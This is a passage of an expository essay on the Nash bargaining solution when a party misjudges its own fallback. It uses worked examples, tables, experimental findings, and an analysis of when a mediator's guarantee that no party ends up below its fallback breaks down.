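# Nash bargaining when a party is wrong about its own disagreement point

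## Bargaining problems, fallbacks and mediators

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950, and it is perhaps the leading model of bargaining in economics. The terms it yields depend on what the parties could achieve together and on each party's fallback, which is what that party would get without an agreement. The disagreement point lists the fallbacks of all the parties.

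Parties often have to estimate their own fallbacks. A worker who turns down an offer does not know exactly what the next one will pay, and a litigant who refuses to settle does not know what the court will award. A party can therefore negotiate with a false belief about its own fallback, and any terms that depend on fallbacks will then be based on the wrong figure.

### The Nash solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. His examples were a single seller and a single buyer, two states trading with each other, and an employer negotiating with a union. He described each person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The feasible set is the region formed by plotting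 every available agreement according to its utility to each person. Its outer edge, the frontier, consists of the agreements at which neither person can gain without the other losing.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates a bargaining problem with a country negotiating its accession to the European Union. The possible agreements are the tariff rates the country might charge on European goods during accession. If the talks fail, the country keeps its present tariff and stays outside. Kıbrıs notes that an agreement needs the consent of all the parties, while any one of them can cause disagreement by refusing.

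The theory also needs some technical conditions. The feasible set is closed and bounded, it is convex (the parties may toss a coin between two agreements, so every point on the line between two feasible points is feasible too), and at least one agreement leaves everybody better off than their fallback. Write u₁ and u₂ for the utilities that an agreement brings to the two parties, and d₁ and d₂ for their fallbacks. The Nash solution is the feasible agreement, at least as good for each party as its fallback, that maximises the product of the gains:

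(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash arrived at this product by writing down properties that a reasonable solution ought to have and proving that only one rule has them all. These properties are now usually stated as four axioms. Efficiency (or Pareto optimality) requires the solution to lie on the frontier. Symmetry requires that if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same. Scale invariance requires that changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility scale does not change the agreement. Contraction independence, better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if some possible agreements are removed but the original solution is still available, it remains the solution.

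The proof first uses scale invariance to set both fallbacks to zero and to choose units so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make every point between it and (1, 1) feasible, and some of those would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that region, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1) as the solution. By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

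Contraction independence is the disputed axiom. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, records that Nash expressed misgivings about it in 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing options can make a problem more favourable to one party, in which case the terms arguably should shift in that party's favour. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from different axioms. The egalitarian solution, which equalises the parties' gains, gives up scale invariance. Both solutions also measure gains from the disagreement point, so a wrong fallback is a problem for them too.

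Nash's worked example shows the effect of maximising the product of two parties' gains. Bill and Jack own nine small objects and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities that Nash assigned to the objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so the total gain would be larger if Bill kept it (14 and 4), but the product would fall to 56. Maximising the product therefore lowers the total gain slightly to raise the smaller gain, with the ball taking the place of a cash payment. The fallback is also unusually secure, because if the swap falls through, each man keeps the things he already has and knows what they are worth to him.

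### Ana and Ben

From here on, we use a simpler case. Ana and Ben can divide 100 units of money if they agree on how to divide it. If they do not agree, Ana gets 30 from elsewhere and Ben gets 20. These are their true fallbacks. The fallbacks total 50, so agreement creates a true surplus, written s, of 50. We also assume that each of them values money in proportion to its amount, so money can stand in for utility.

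If Ana receives x, her gain is x − 30 and Ben's gain is (100 − x) − 20, or 80 − x. The Nash solution is the value of x that maximizes (x − 30)(80 − x).

| Ana receives | Ben receives | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 55 | 45 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

The product of their gains is largest when Ana gets x = 55 and Ben gets 45, because its derivative, 110 − 2x, is zero there. An even split of 50 each gives a smaller product because Ana would gain only 20 while Ben would gain 30.

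Whenever the parties can pass money freely between them, the same reasoning gives a formula. The two gains must add up to the surplus, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each party therefore receives its fallback plus half the surplus:

Ana's share = Ana's fallback + s/2 = 30 + 25 = 55

Ben's share = Ben's fallback + s/2 = 20 + 25 = 45

Nash also concluded that bargainers with a common medium of exchange each end up with the same money profit. In the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) describes the Nash solution in general as an extension of this equal-gains rule to frontiers that are not straight lines.

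The simple formula depends on the frontier being a straight line. In Kıbrıs's accession example, with tariffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the candidate country's utility equals the tariff and the Union's equals 1 minus the tariff. The solution is then a tariff of one half. If the candidate country becomes risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the solution drops to one third, which suits the Union better, even though neither side's fallback has changed. Risk aversion bends the frontier, so the solution no longer divides the tariff range equally. Ana and Ben's frontier is straight, which makes it easier to see the effect of a mistaken fallback by itself.

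### What a mediator has to promise

An agreement is individually rational if each party gets at least its fallback from it. For Ana and Ben, this covers every division of the 100 that gives Ana between 30 and 80. The condition is weak, since it lets one party take the whole surplus. The Nash solution satisfies it by construction, but some well-known rules do not. A utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the parties' utilities and ignores the disagreement point. Every full division of the money between Ana and Ben has the same sum, so the rule ranks 10 for Ana and 90 for Ben level with 55 and 45, even though Ana would refuse the 10 and take her fallback of 30.

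A mediator is a third party that proposes or computes an agreement on behalf of the bargaining parties, who are its principals. It may also give them information, and it may have its own preferences over the outcome. Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of a bargaining rule. The rule can describe the agreement that rational bargainers will reach by themselves, which was Nash's reading, or it can prescribe an agreement to them, much as an arbitrator would. A mediator who applies the Nash solution uses it as a prescription.

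Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, in *Mediating conflict in the lab*, start from a theoretical result that a mediator can improve the chances of peace between two opponents even if it has no resources, knows less than they do and cannot enforce anything. In their experiment, two subjects negotiate over a resource. If the talks end in conflict, each subject's payoff depends on both subjects' strengths, which they know only privately, so the mediator cannot see the fallback payoffs.

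A mediator that cannot enforce an outcome needs the principals' consent, so the least it can promise is individual rationality, meaning that neither will end up below their fallback. Ana and Ben have opposed interests over the surplus, so they would never both prefer one promise about its division to another. The promise of individual rationality takes nothing from either of them that the other would have conceded anyway. Without it, a principal who expected to do worse than the fallback would have no reason to take part. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, argue that only individually rational procedures are feasible, because each party can enforce disagreement alone.

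But the offers a party actually refuses depend on what it thinks it would get by refusing. Ana turns down 10 because she believes she can get 30. If she believed she could get only 5, she would accept 10.

### True, believed and reported fallbacks

Ana's fallback can mean three different figures. Her true fallback is what she would get without an agreement, here 30. Her believed fallback is what she thinks she would get. Her reported fallback is the figure she gives the mediator.

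The difference between the true and the believed fallback is her error:

e = true fallback − believed fallback

The error e is positive when Ana is too pessimistic about her fallback. If she puts it at 20, then e = 10 and she sees a surplus of 60 instead of the actual 50. If she puts it at 40, then e = −10 and she sees a surplus of 40.

A fallback can also be a gamble, since Nash's theory of utility covers mixtures of outcomes with probabilities attached. Suppose that without an agreement Ana has an even chance of receiving 60 and otherwise receives nothing. Her true fallback is still 30. If she thinks the chance is one in three, she believes her fallback is 20 and is wrong by 10. If she judges the chance correctly, refuses a deal and ends up with nothing, she has been unlucky but made no error about her fallback.

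Apart from any mistake about her fallback, Ana has a motive to exaggerate it, because a higher reported fallback earns her a larger share under the Nash solution. Kalai and Rosenthal (1978), in *Arbitration of Two-Party Disputes under Ignorance*, noted that an arbitrator who lacks information may have to ask the disputants for it, and that disputants who know how their answers will be used may have reasons to hide the truth. They showed that an arbitrator can make honesty an equilibrium by checking each side's report against the other's. Their scheme, however, requires both players to be completely informed. If Ana is wrong about her own fallback, her honest report to the mediator will contain the same mistake.

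In what follows, Ana reports what she believes, everyone knows Ben's fallback, and the mediator computes the Nash solution from the reports. Honest reporting is a substantial assumption. Van Damme and Lang study parties who know their own fallbacks and may lie about them, in situations where agreement is always better for both than disagreement. If the two fallbacks are statistically independent and agreement is certain, the size of Ana's fallback doesn't affect which terms she prefers, because she never receives it. Whatever her fallback is, she will report the figure that brings her the best terms. A procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement therefore cannot make her expected terms depend on her fallback. Van Damme and Lang prove that this still holds for correlated fallbacks if the frontier is a straight line and every combination of possible fallbacks has positive probability.

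Their theorem covers cases much like Ana and Ben's, and it means that a mediator facing strategic principals could not simply apply "fallback plus half the surplus" to whatever they report. The assumption of honesty fits best where the mediator works from records, or from instructions that Ana has no thought of inflating, for example because she regards the mediator as her own adviser. The assumption also separates the effect of error from the effect of lying. If Ana were both mistaken and lying, the two effects could partly cancel, and one could infer little about either from the terms.

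Nash's model does not allow a party to be wrong about its own disagreement point. Nash assumed that each bargainer "can accurately compare his desires for various things" and has full knowledge of the other's preferences. Crawford describes the feasible utilities and the disagreement utilities as the data of the problem, and both are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Later work relaxed part of this. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) generalised the Nash solution to bargainers who hold private information. But the standard assumption in that literature, which van Damme and Lang also adopt, is that each party already knows its own private facts when the bargaining starts. Ben may not know Ana's fallback, but Ana does. The case where Ana is wrong about her own fallback is a different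 departure from Nash's model.

For now, a party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement, whether from an impasse or from walking away to another deal, though the two can affect the terms differently. Suppose Ben's fallback is fixed at 20 and Ana's report of hers is off by e. How far do the terms move from 55 and 45, and who gains? If the mediator has promised that nobody will end up below their fallback, and has kept that promise on the figures it was given, is Ana still sure of getting at least 30?

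## How an error about the fallback changes the agreed terms

Suppose Ana believes that she would get only 10 without an agreement, when she would actually get 30. Her error e is 20. Ben's fallback is 20, as before, and the mediator works out the Nash solution from Ana's believed fallback and Ben's actual one. The believed surplus is 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 instead of 50, and each party gets half of it on top of the fallback the mediator used. Ana therefore receives 10 + 35 = 45 and Ben receives 55. With the right figure, she would have received 55 and he would have received 45, so she gets 10 less, and he gets 10 more, because she underestimated her fallback.

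### The size of the loss

Ana loses half of her error because pessimism has two effects that partly offset each other. Each unit by which she understates her fallback takes one unit off the amount she gets before the parties divide the surplus. It also adds one unit to the believed surplus, and half of that unit comes back to her. In symbols (the derivations here are our own arithmetic unless we name a source):

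Ana's share = (30 − e) + (50 + e)/2 = 55 − e/2

Ben's share = 20 + (50 + e)/2 = 45 + e/2

The two shares always add up to 100, so her pessimism destroys nothing. Ben gains exactly what she loses.

The fraction is one half only if the parties bargain on equal terms. The weighted Nash solution drops Nash's symmetry axiom and maximises (x − 30)ᵃ(80 − x)¹⁻ᵃ, where a is Ana's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. When the parties divide money, Ana gets her fallback plus the fraction a of the surplus. If she understates her fallback by e, the calculated surplus grows by e and her share of it grows by a × e, so she loses (1 − a)e overall. The table shows what happens when she believes her fallback is 10 instead of 30.

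| Ana's weight a | Share with the right belief | Share when she believes 10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 66 | 4 |

The same mistake lowers a weak bargainer's share by four times as much as a strong bargainer's, because the weak bargainer's share comes mostly from the fallback and the strong bargainer's mostly from the surplus. At a bargaining weight of 0.2, Ana gets less than the 30 she could have had by walking away. At a weight of 1, she would get everything above Ben's fallback, whatever she believed about her own.

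The loss grows with the number of parties. If n parties with equal weights divide the money, each gets 1/n of the surplus, so a pessimist recovers only e/n and loses (1 − 1/n)e. Each of the others gains e/n. Suppose Cara joins Ana and Ben with a fallback of 20, the same as Ben's, and there are still 100 units to divide. The surplus is 30 and the shares are 40, 30 and 30. If Ana believes her fallback is 18, the believed surplus rises to 42 and the shares become 32, 34 and 34. She loses 8, which is two thirds of her error of 12.

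### When a bystander loses too

These formulas assume that the parties can transfer money freely between them, but the direction of the effect holds more generally. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, held the feasible set fixed and found that the best-known solutions all give a party more when its disagreement payoff rises and the others' stay the same. A party that understates its fallback will therefore not gain by it.

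Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, that only the party whose fallback rises should gain. With two parties it is no stronger, because on the frontier one can gain only if the other loses, but with three or more it can fail. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, reports that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both violate it and the egalitarian solution satisfies it.

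Where the stronger property fails, someone who has made no mistake can lose from another party's pessimism. In an example of our own, Ana and Cara live on one road and Ben lives on another. The three must agree how to divide a repair budget of 90 between the roads, and each unit spent on a road gives one unit of utility to each person who lives on it. They cannot pay each other. Ben and Cara have fallbacks of 0. Ana's true fallback is 42, because she has another way to reach her house.

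If the first road gets t and Ana's fallback is 42, the product of the gains is (t − 42) × t × (90 − t). It is largest at t = 70, where Ana and Cara each get 70 and Ben gets 20. If Ana believes her fallback is 0, the product becomes t × t × (90 − t), which is largest at t = 60. Ana and Cara then get 60 each and Ben gets 30. Cara loses 10 units because of Ana's error, since the Nash solution allocates less to the first road when Ana's gain appears larger, and Cara benefits from that road as much as Ana does.

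The egalitarian solution protects Cara from this. With Ana's true fallback, it gives all three a gain of 24, so Ana gets 66 and the others get 24 each. Cara's road has had 66 units of repairs, so the rule would, oddly, have to keep 42 units of the benefit from her although nobody else could use them. If Ana then believes that her fallback is 0, everyone gets 45, so Ben and Cara each gain 21. Bossert proves that under the egalitarian solution, when one party's fallback rises, the others always lose equal amounts.

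Bossert also describes what he calls the transfer paradox, in which one party's fallback rises, another's falls, and either the party whose fallback fell does better or the party whose fallback rose does worse. The Nash solution permits this in the road example. Suppose Ana's true fallback is 0 and Cara's is 10. With correct beliefs, the first road gets about 62. If Ana believes her fallback is 42 and Cara believes hers is 0, it gets 70. Cara comes out about 8 units ahead despite being too pessimistic, because Ana's optimism outweighs Cara's pessimism.

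How often this happens depends on the shape of the frontier. In *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution*, Engwerda and Douven (2007) derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the Nash solution to have the stronger property for small changes in the disagreement point. The property holds, for example, when the parties are dividing money, as the shares of 32, 34 and 34 illustrate.

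These results also assume that everyone has to agree. According to a summary of theoretical and experimental work from the University of Nottingham, a party's payoff under unanimity rises with its disagreement value. If a majority can decide, the others would have to offer more to win over a party with a high disagreement value, so they may leave it out. Its payoff can then fall as its disagreement value rises. Under majority rule, a pessimist who asks for little might therefore gain from the mistake by being included.

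### Curved frontiers and two rival solutions

Ana and Ben's frontier is a straight line with equal terms of exchange, so the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give the same point. We need a curved frontier to tell them apart. Let Ana's utility be u₁ and Ben's be u₂, and let the frontier be u₂ = 1 − u₁². Ana's true fallback is 0.3, but she believes it is 0. Ben's fallback is 0.

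If Ana and Ben divide one unit of money and only Ana's utility is the square root of the amount received, they face the same frontier as the risk-averse candidate country in the accession example.

The egalitarian solution equalises the two parties' gains, so it requires a common scale for their utilities. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids this by measuring gains as proportions. It uses an ideal point, which combines the most that each party could get while the other still received its fallback. The solution is the highest feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, so each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

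With the true fallback, the calculations go as follows.

- **Nash.** Maximise (u₁ − 0.3)(1 − u₁²). The derivative is zero where 1 + 0.6u₁ − 3u₁² = 0, which gives u₁ = 0.686.
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky.** Ana could get at most 1, a gain of 0.7. Ben could get at most 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, a gain of 0.91. His gain must therefore be 1.3 times hers, so 1 − u₁² = 1.3(u₁ − 0.3) and u₁ = 0.696.
- **Egalitarian.** The gains are equal, so 1 − u₁² = u₁ − 0.3 and u₁ = 0.745.

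Repeating the calculations with a fallback of 0 gives the terms that Ana gets when she is wrong.

| Solution | Ana, fallback 0.3 | Ana, fallback believed to be 0 | Ana's loss | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.686 | 0.577 | 0.109 | 0.137 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.696 | 0.618 | 0.078 | 0.103 |
| Egalitarian | 0.745 | 0.618 | 0.127 | 0.173 |

Ana loses under all three solutions, but always by less than 0.15, half the size of her error. Her loss is smallest under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because her mistake also changes the ideal point. When she puts her fallback at 0, her largest possible gain grows from 0.7 to 1, while Ben's grows only from 0.91 to 1. The solution sets the parties' gains in proportion to these maxima, so she gets a larger share of the gains, which partly offsets her loss from the lower starting point.

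For the Nash solution, half the error turns out to be a ceiling. Write f(x) for what Ben gets when Ana gets x, and d for her fallback. At the solution, f(x) − d₂ + (x − d)f′(x) = 0, where d₂ is Ben's fallback. Differentiating with respect to d shows how far Ana's payoff moves for each unit of her fallback:

dx/dd = 1 / (2 + (x − d) f″(x)/f′(x))

On a straight frontier, f″ is zero and the response is one half. On a curved one, f′ and f″ are both negative, so the fraction is positive and the response is less than one half. So under the Nash solution with equal weights, neither party's loss can exceed half its error, when both are measured in utility. Under the egalitarian solution, the response is 1/(1 + m), where m is what Ben gives up for each unit that Ana receives, so her loss can be nearly as large as her error if m is small.

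The ceiling does not apply to money. If Ana's utility is the square root of her money, a fallback utility of 0.3 is worth 0.09 in cash. Overlooking it reduces her share of the money from 47% to 33%, a loss of about 0.14, which is more than the fallback is worth. To someone this risk-averse, even a small fallback is much better than nothing, so the Nash solution gives her much better terms when she knows about it.

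### When both parties are wrong

In the money case, an error by Ben changes Ana's share by as much as an equal error of her own, but in the opposite direction. If her error is e₁ and his is e₂, her loss is (e₁ − e₂)/2. Two equally pessimistic parties therefore reach the same terms as two well-informed ones. If Ana believes 20 and Ben believes 10, the believed surplus is 70 and she gets 20 + 35 = 55, the same as if both were well informed. With n equal parties, each party's loss is its own error minus the group's average error, so a party loses only if it is more pessimistic than average.

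This follows from a more general property of the Nash solution: if the disagreement point moves along the straight line towards the solution, the solution stays where it is. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (Peters and van Damme, 1991) uses this property as the main axiom in a new derivation of the Nash solution. The derivation relies mainly on axioms about changes in the disagreement point and does not need the disputed axiom of contraction independence.

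Suppose that if talks break down, there is an even chance that Ana and Ben will later settle on 55 and 45, and otherwise they get 30 and 20. Ana's fallback is then the average of 30 and 55, which is 42.5, and Ben's is 32.5. The surplus shrinks to 25, and splitting it equally still gives them 55 and 45. A chance of settling later on the same terms gives neither side a reason to ask for different terms now. If they are both wrong about that chance by the same amount, their fallbacks are both wrong but the terms are still right, as long as they believe some surplus remains.

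Errors therefore cancel if they move the believed disagreement point along this line. When the parties divide money on equal terms, the line runs through points that give both of them equal gains, so equal errors cancel. If Ana has a bargaining weight of 0.8, the line is less steep, and her error has to be four times Ben's to cancel it. On the curved frontier, with fallbacks of 0.3 and 0, the line rises by 1.37 for each unit that Ana gains, so it takes an error of 0.137 by Ben to cancel an error of 0.1 by Ana. If both underestimate their fallbacks by 0.1, Ana's Nash payoff falls from 0.686 to 0.676, compared with 0.648 if only she does.

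The egalitarian solution has the same property. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses a version of the axiom to characterise a class of weighted egalitarian solutions. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not have it, because the ideal point moves when the fallbacks do. On the curved frontier with both fallbacks at 0, it gives each party 0.618. Moving both fallbacks halfway towards that point, to 0.309, lowers Ana's payoff to 0.600. Under this solution, errors in proportion to the parties' gains can therefore change the agreed terms.

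Reasonable-looking terms are therefore poor evidence that the parties' beliefs are accurate. Ana and Ben could agree to a division of 55 and 45 whether they both know their fallbacks or each underestimates their own by 10.

### When a party overestimates its fallback

If Ana is too optimistic about her fallback, her error e is negative, and the formula 55 − e/2 gives her more than 55. But her optimism also shrinks the believed surplus, and once no believed surplus remains, she will see no terms worth accepting.

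| Ana believes | Believed surplus | Ana receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 50 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| 70 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| 78 | 2 | 79 | 21 |
| 85 | none | 30 | 20 |

Up to a believed fallback of 80, Ana gains half a unit for every unit by which she overestimates her fallback. If she believes it is 85, she will agree only to more than 85, but Ben will not accept less than 20, which leaves at most 80 for her, so there is no deal. She takes her fallback expecting 85 and gets 30, which is 25 less than the 55 she would have had with a correct belief. Ben also gets 25 less, though he made no mistake.

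Moderate optimism thus gets Ana the same terms as the deliberate exaggeration discussed earlier. The two can lead to different outcomes when the claim is too high. If Ana were only pretending to have a fallback of 85, she could back down when she saw the talks failing, because she would know that 60 or 70 was well above her real alternative. If she believed it, she would see an offer of 75 as a loss of 10 and refuse it.

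When both parties overestimate their fallbacks, they reach a deal only if the two overestimates together come to less than the true surplus of 50. If Ana overestimates by 30 and Ben by 25, they reach no deal, although each could have reached one with a well-informed partner. Equal errors cancel in the agreed terms, so the terms don't show how close the parties came to having no deal. If both overestimate by 24, they settle on 55 and 45, just as if they had been right. If both overestimate by 26, they reach no deal and get their true fallbacks of 30 and 20.

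In the money case, then, a pessimistic party gives part of the surplus to the other side, but the total stays at 100. An optimistic party takes part of the other side's surplus, but if it is too optimistic, the entire surplus is lost.

### Bias and noise

So far Ana's error has had a fixed size and direction. An error that goes in one direction on average is called bias, and an error that averages out to zero is called noise.

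In the money case, noise in Ana's belief about her fallback does no harm on average as long as there is always a deal, because her share changes linearly with her belief. If she is equally likely to believe 20 or 40, she receives 50 or 60, which averages 55. The errors cancel only over many negotiations, and in any single one the noise still raises or lowers her share by 5. If she consistently underestimates her fallback by 10, she loses 5 every time.

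The result no longer holds once some of the errors are large enough to prevent a deal. Suppose Ana believes her fallback is 10 in three negotiations out of four, and 90 in the fourth. Her average belief is 30, which is correct. She receives 45 in each of the first three and her fallback of 30 in the fourth, where there is no deal, so she averages 41.25 instead of 55. Ben gets 55 three times and 20 once, an average of 46.25, which is slightly more than the 45 he would otherwise get. A quarter of the surplus is lost. Someone who checked only Ana's average belief would find no error, even though she loses almost 14 units per negotiation.

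Noise also wastes value on a curved frontier, even if every negotiation succeeds. Suppose Ana's true fallback is 0.3 on the earlier frontier, but she is equally likely to believe it is 0 or 0.6. Under the Nash solution she gets 0.577 or 0.811, an average of 0.694, slightly more than the 0.686 she gets when she is right. Ben's average falls from 0.529 to 0.504. Under the egalitarian solution both lose about 0.006 on average. Value is wasted because the average of two points on a curved frontier lies inside it. The parties could therefore always do better by settling on one set of terms than by letting the terms vary with Ana's beliefs, although under the Nash solution Ana would have no reason to want that.

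A related literature studies uncertain fallbacks. It includes *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) and *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990). *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) considers a known feasible set with an uncertain disagreement point. It characterises a family of "linear" solutions that includes the Nash and egalitarian solutions.

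If a fallback is uncertain and Ana judges the chances correctly, she makes no error, but the arithmetic is the same as for a noisy belief. Settling now on the average fallback corresponds to Ana having the right belief, and waiting to learn the true fallback corresponds to her having a belief that scatters around the right one. On the curved frontier, both parties would rather settle early under the egalitarian solution, but Ana would rather wait under the Nash solution.

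### How strongly people respond to fallbacks

The figure of e/2 assumes that terms follow fallbacks as closely as the theory predicts. This holds when a mediator applies the formula, but experiments suggest that people who bargain by themselves respond less to fallbacks.

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had subjects bargain over a sum of money against changing opponents. Each round, the computer randomly drew new, unequal disagreement payoffs between 5% and 45% of the sum. Both players knew the sum and both payoffs. Some subjects played the Nash demand game, in which each player names a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands total no more than the sum, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get their disagreement payoffs. Other subjects bargained freely, exchanging proposals until one player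 accepted or time ran out.

The theory predicts that a player gains half a unit when their own fallback rises by one unit and loses half a unit when their opponent's does. Both effects were only about 0.2 in the demand game and 0.3 in free bargaining, so subjects responded roughly 40% and 60% as much as predicted. The pattern held in early and late rounds and with moderate changes in the stakes.

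Unequal bargaining weights cannot explain such a weak response. If a player has a weight of a, their own fallback has an effect of 1 − a and their opponent's has an effect of a, so the two always add up to 1. Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard expected utility models also fail to explain it, even when they allow for risk aversion. A simple model in which players also care about each other's payoffs accounts for the main results.

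A second experiment suggests that bargainers are drawn to an even split. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks by using a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence for each correct string. Each pair then bargained over £10. One member of each pair had shorter strings to encode, which usually gave that player the higher fallback. In about a quarter of the 440 pairings, one player's fallback was more than £5, so an even split would have given that player less than the fallback.

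The table gives the sum of the two effects, which should be 1 if people respond fully.

| | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Free bargaining | 0.67 | 0.82 |

When an even split was acceptable to both sides, 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% in free bargaining were even splits. When one side's fallback exceeded half the sum, the shares were 5% and 8%. In free bargaining with such a fallback, the 95% confidence interval for the combined effect was 0.63 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with either a full response or one well short of it.

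Every subject in these experiments knew both fallbacks, so the results measure how sensitive terms are to fallbacks, not how false beliefs affect them. If people respond to a fallback they only believe they have as they do to one shown on a screen, Ana would lose around 4 units from her error of 20 in the demand game, or 6 in free bargaining, compared with 10 under the formula. The second experiment also suggests that optimism might affect the terms more than pessimism. If Ana believes her fallback is 10, she will still be content with an even split, and many pairs would agree on one. If she believes it is 60, she will refuse an even split, and her belief will probably have nearly its full effect on the terms.

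How a mediator presents the problem may also matter. Anbarci and Feltovich conjecture that if players received their fallbacks at the outset and bargained only over the remainder, they would mostly split the remainder evenly, which amounts to a full response. A mediator who tells Ana and Ben that they have a surplus of 70 to share would be presenting the problem this way. They would then tend to split the surplus evenly instead of the whole 100, and Ana would bear the full loss of 10.

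## When a guarantee based on believed fallbacks fails

The mediator promised Ana and Ben that neither would end up below their fallback. If the mediator knows only what they believe, it can check that promise only against their believed fallbacks. The believed guarantee holds when each party gets at least what it thinks it would get without an agreement, and the true guarantee holds when each gets at least what it would actually get without one. The Nash solution always satisfies the believed guarantee, but it satisfies the true one only if the error is small enough compared with the surplus.

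When a deal gives each party at least its believed fallback, only a party that underestimates its fallback can end up with less than its true one. A party that is right about its fallback, or overestimates it, gets at least the believed figure, which is no lower than the true one. Overestimating may prevent a deal, but the party then gets its true fallback.

### How large an error the surplus can absorb

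Suppose Ana's true fallback is d and the true surplus is s. With equal bargaining weights and a correct belief, she would get d + s/2. If she understates her fallback by e, she loses half of e and gets:

d + s/2 − e/2

This is at least d as long as e ≤ s, because her half of the surplus then covers her half of the error. If the error equals the whole surplus, she gets exactly d.

Ana is well protected when her true fallback is 30 and the surplus is 50. She would end up below 30 only if she understated her fallback by more than 50, which means believing that she would be more than 20 in debt without an agreement.

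If Ana has a bargaining weight of a, a correct belief gives her a gain of as, and an error costs her (1 − a)e. The true guarantee therefore holds if

e ≤ as/(1 − a)

With a surplus of 50, she can tolerate an error of up to 200 if her bargaining weight is 0.8, but only 12.5 if it is 0.2. A weaker bargainer gets a smaller share of the surplus to offset the error, and also loses more for each unit of error.

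Among n equal parties, each has a weight of 1/n, and the condition becomes

e ≤ s/(n − 1)

Adding principals shrinks the buffer because each party gets a smaller share of the surplus. Each party also recovers less of what it gives away by understating its fallback, because it shares the extra believed surplus with more parties.

| Number of parties | Largest safe error, total surplus of 50 | Largest safe error, surplus of 25 per party |
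|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| 11 | 5 | 27.5 |

In the last column, each newcomer adds enough to keep Ana's gain at 25 when her belief is correct. The limit still falls, because she recovers a smaller share of her error as the group grows. In a very large group she recovers almost none of it, so she is safe only if her error is no larger than that gain of 25.

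A newcomer can also reduce the surplus. When Cara joined with a fallback of 20 and there were still 100 units to divide, the surplus fell from 50 to 30, and the largest error Ana could make without getting less than her true fallback fell from 50 to 15. If Ana believes her fallback is 10 instead of 30, she gets 45 when she bargains with Ben alone. With Cara at the table, she gets about 26.7, which is less than the 30 she would get by walking away.

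Ana's guarantee also depends on Ben's error. If her error is e₁ and his is e₂, the guarantee holds when e₁ − e₂ ≤ s. Suppose Ana believes her fallback is 10 when it is 30, and Ben believes his is 60 when it is 20. Her mistake alone would leave her with 45, and his alone would leave her with 35. Together they leave her with 25, which is below her true fallback of 30.

A similar limit applies on a curved frontier, although the surplus is no longer a single number. With two equal parties, Ana's loss under the Nash solution is at most half her error, measured in utility. She therefore still gets at least her true fallback if her error is no more than twice the gain she would have had with a correct belief.

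### Three cases

In each of the following cases, Ben knows that his fallback is 20 and Ana underestimates hers.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true fallback | 30 | 60 | 85 |
| Ana's believed fallback | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Error | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| True surplus | 50 | 20 | −5 |
| Ana receives | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Gain she believes she made | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Her true gain | 15 | −5 | −20 |

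Case A is the example from the previous section. The guarantee holds, since Ana gets 15 more than her true fallback, but it doesn't prevent her from losing 10 through her mistake.

In case B, the guarantee fails because Ana accepts 55 when her true fallback is 60. Both parties could have gained from an agreement, since correct beliefs would have given Ana 70 and Ben 30. Ben instead gets 45, which is 25 more than his fallback. The true surplus is only 20, so he gains all of it plus 5 that Ana would have had without an agreement.

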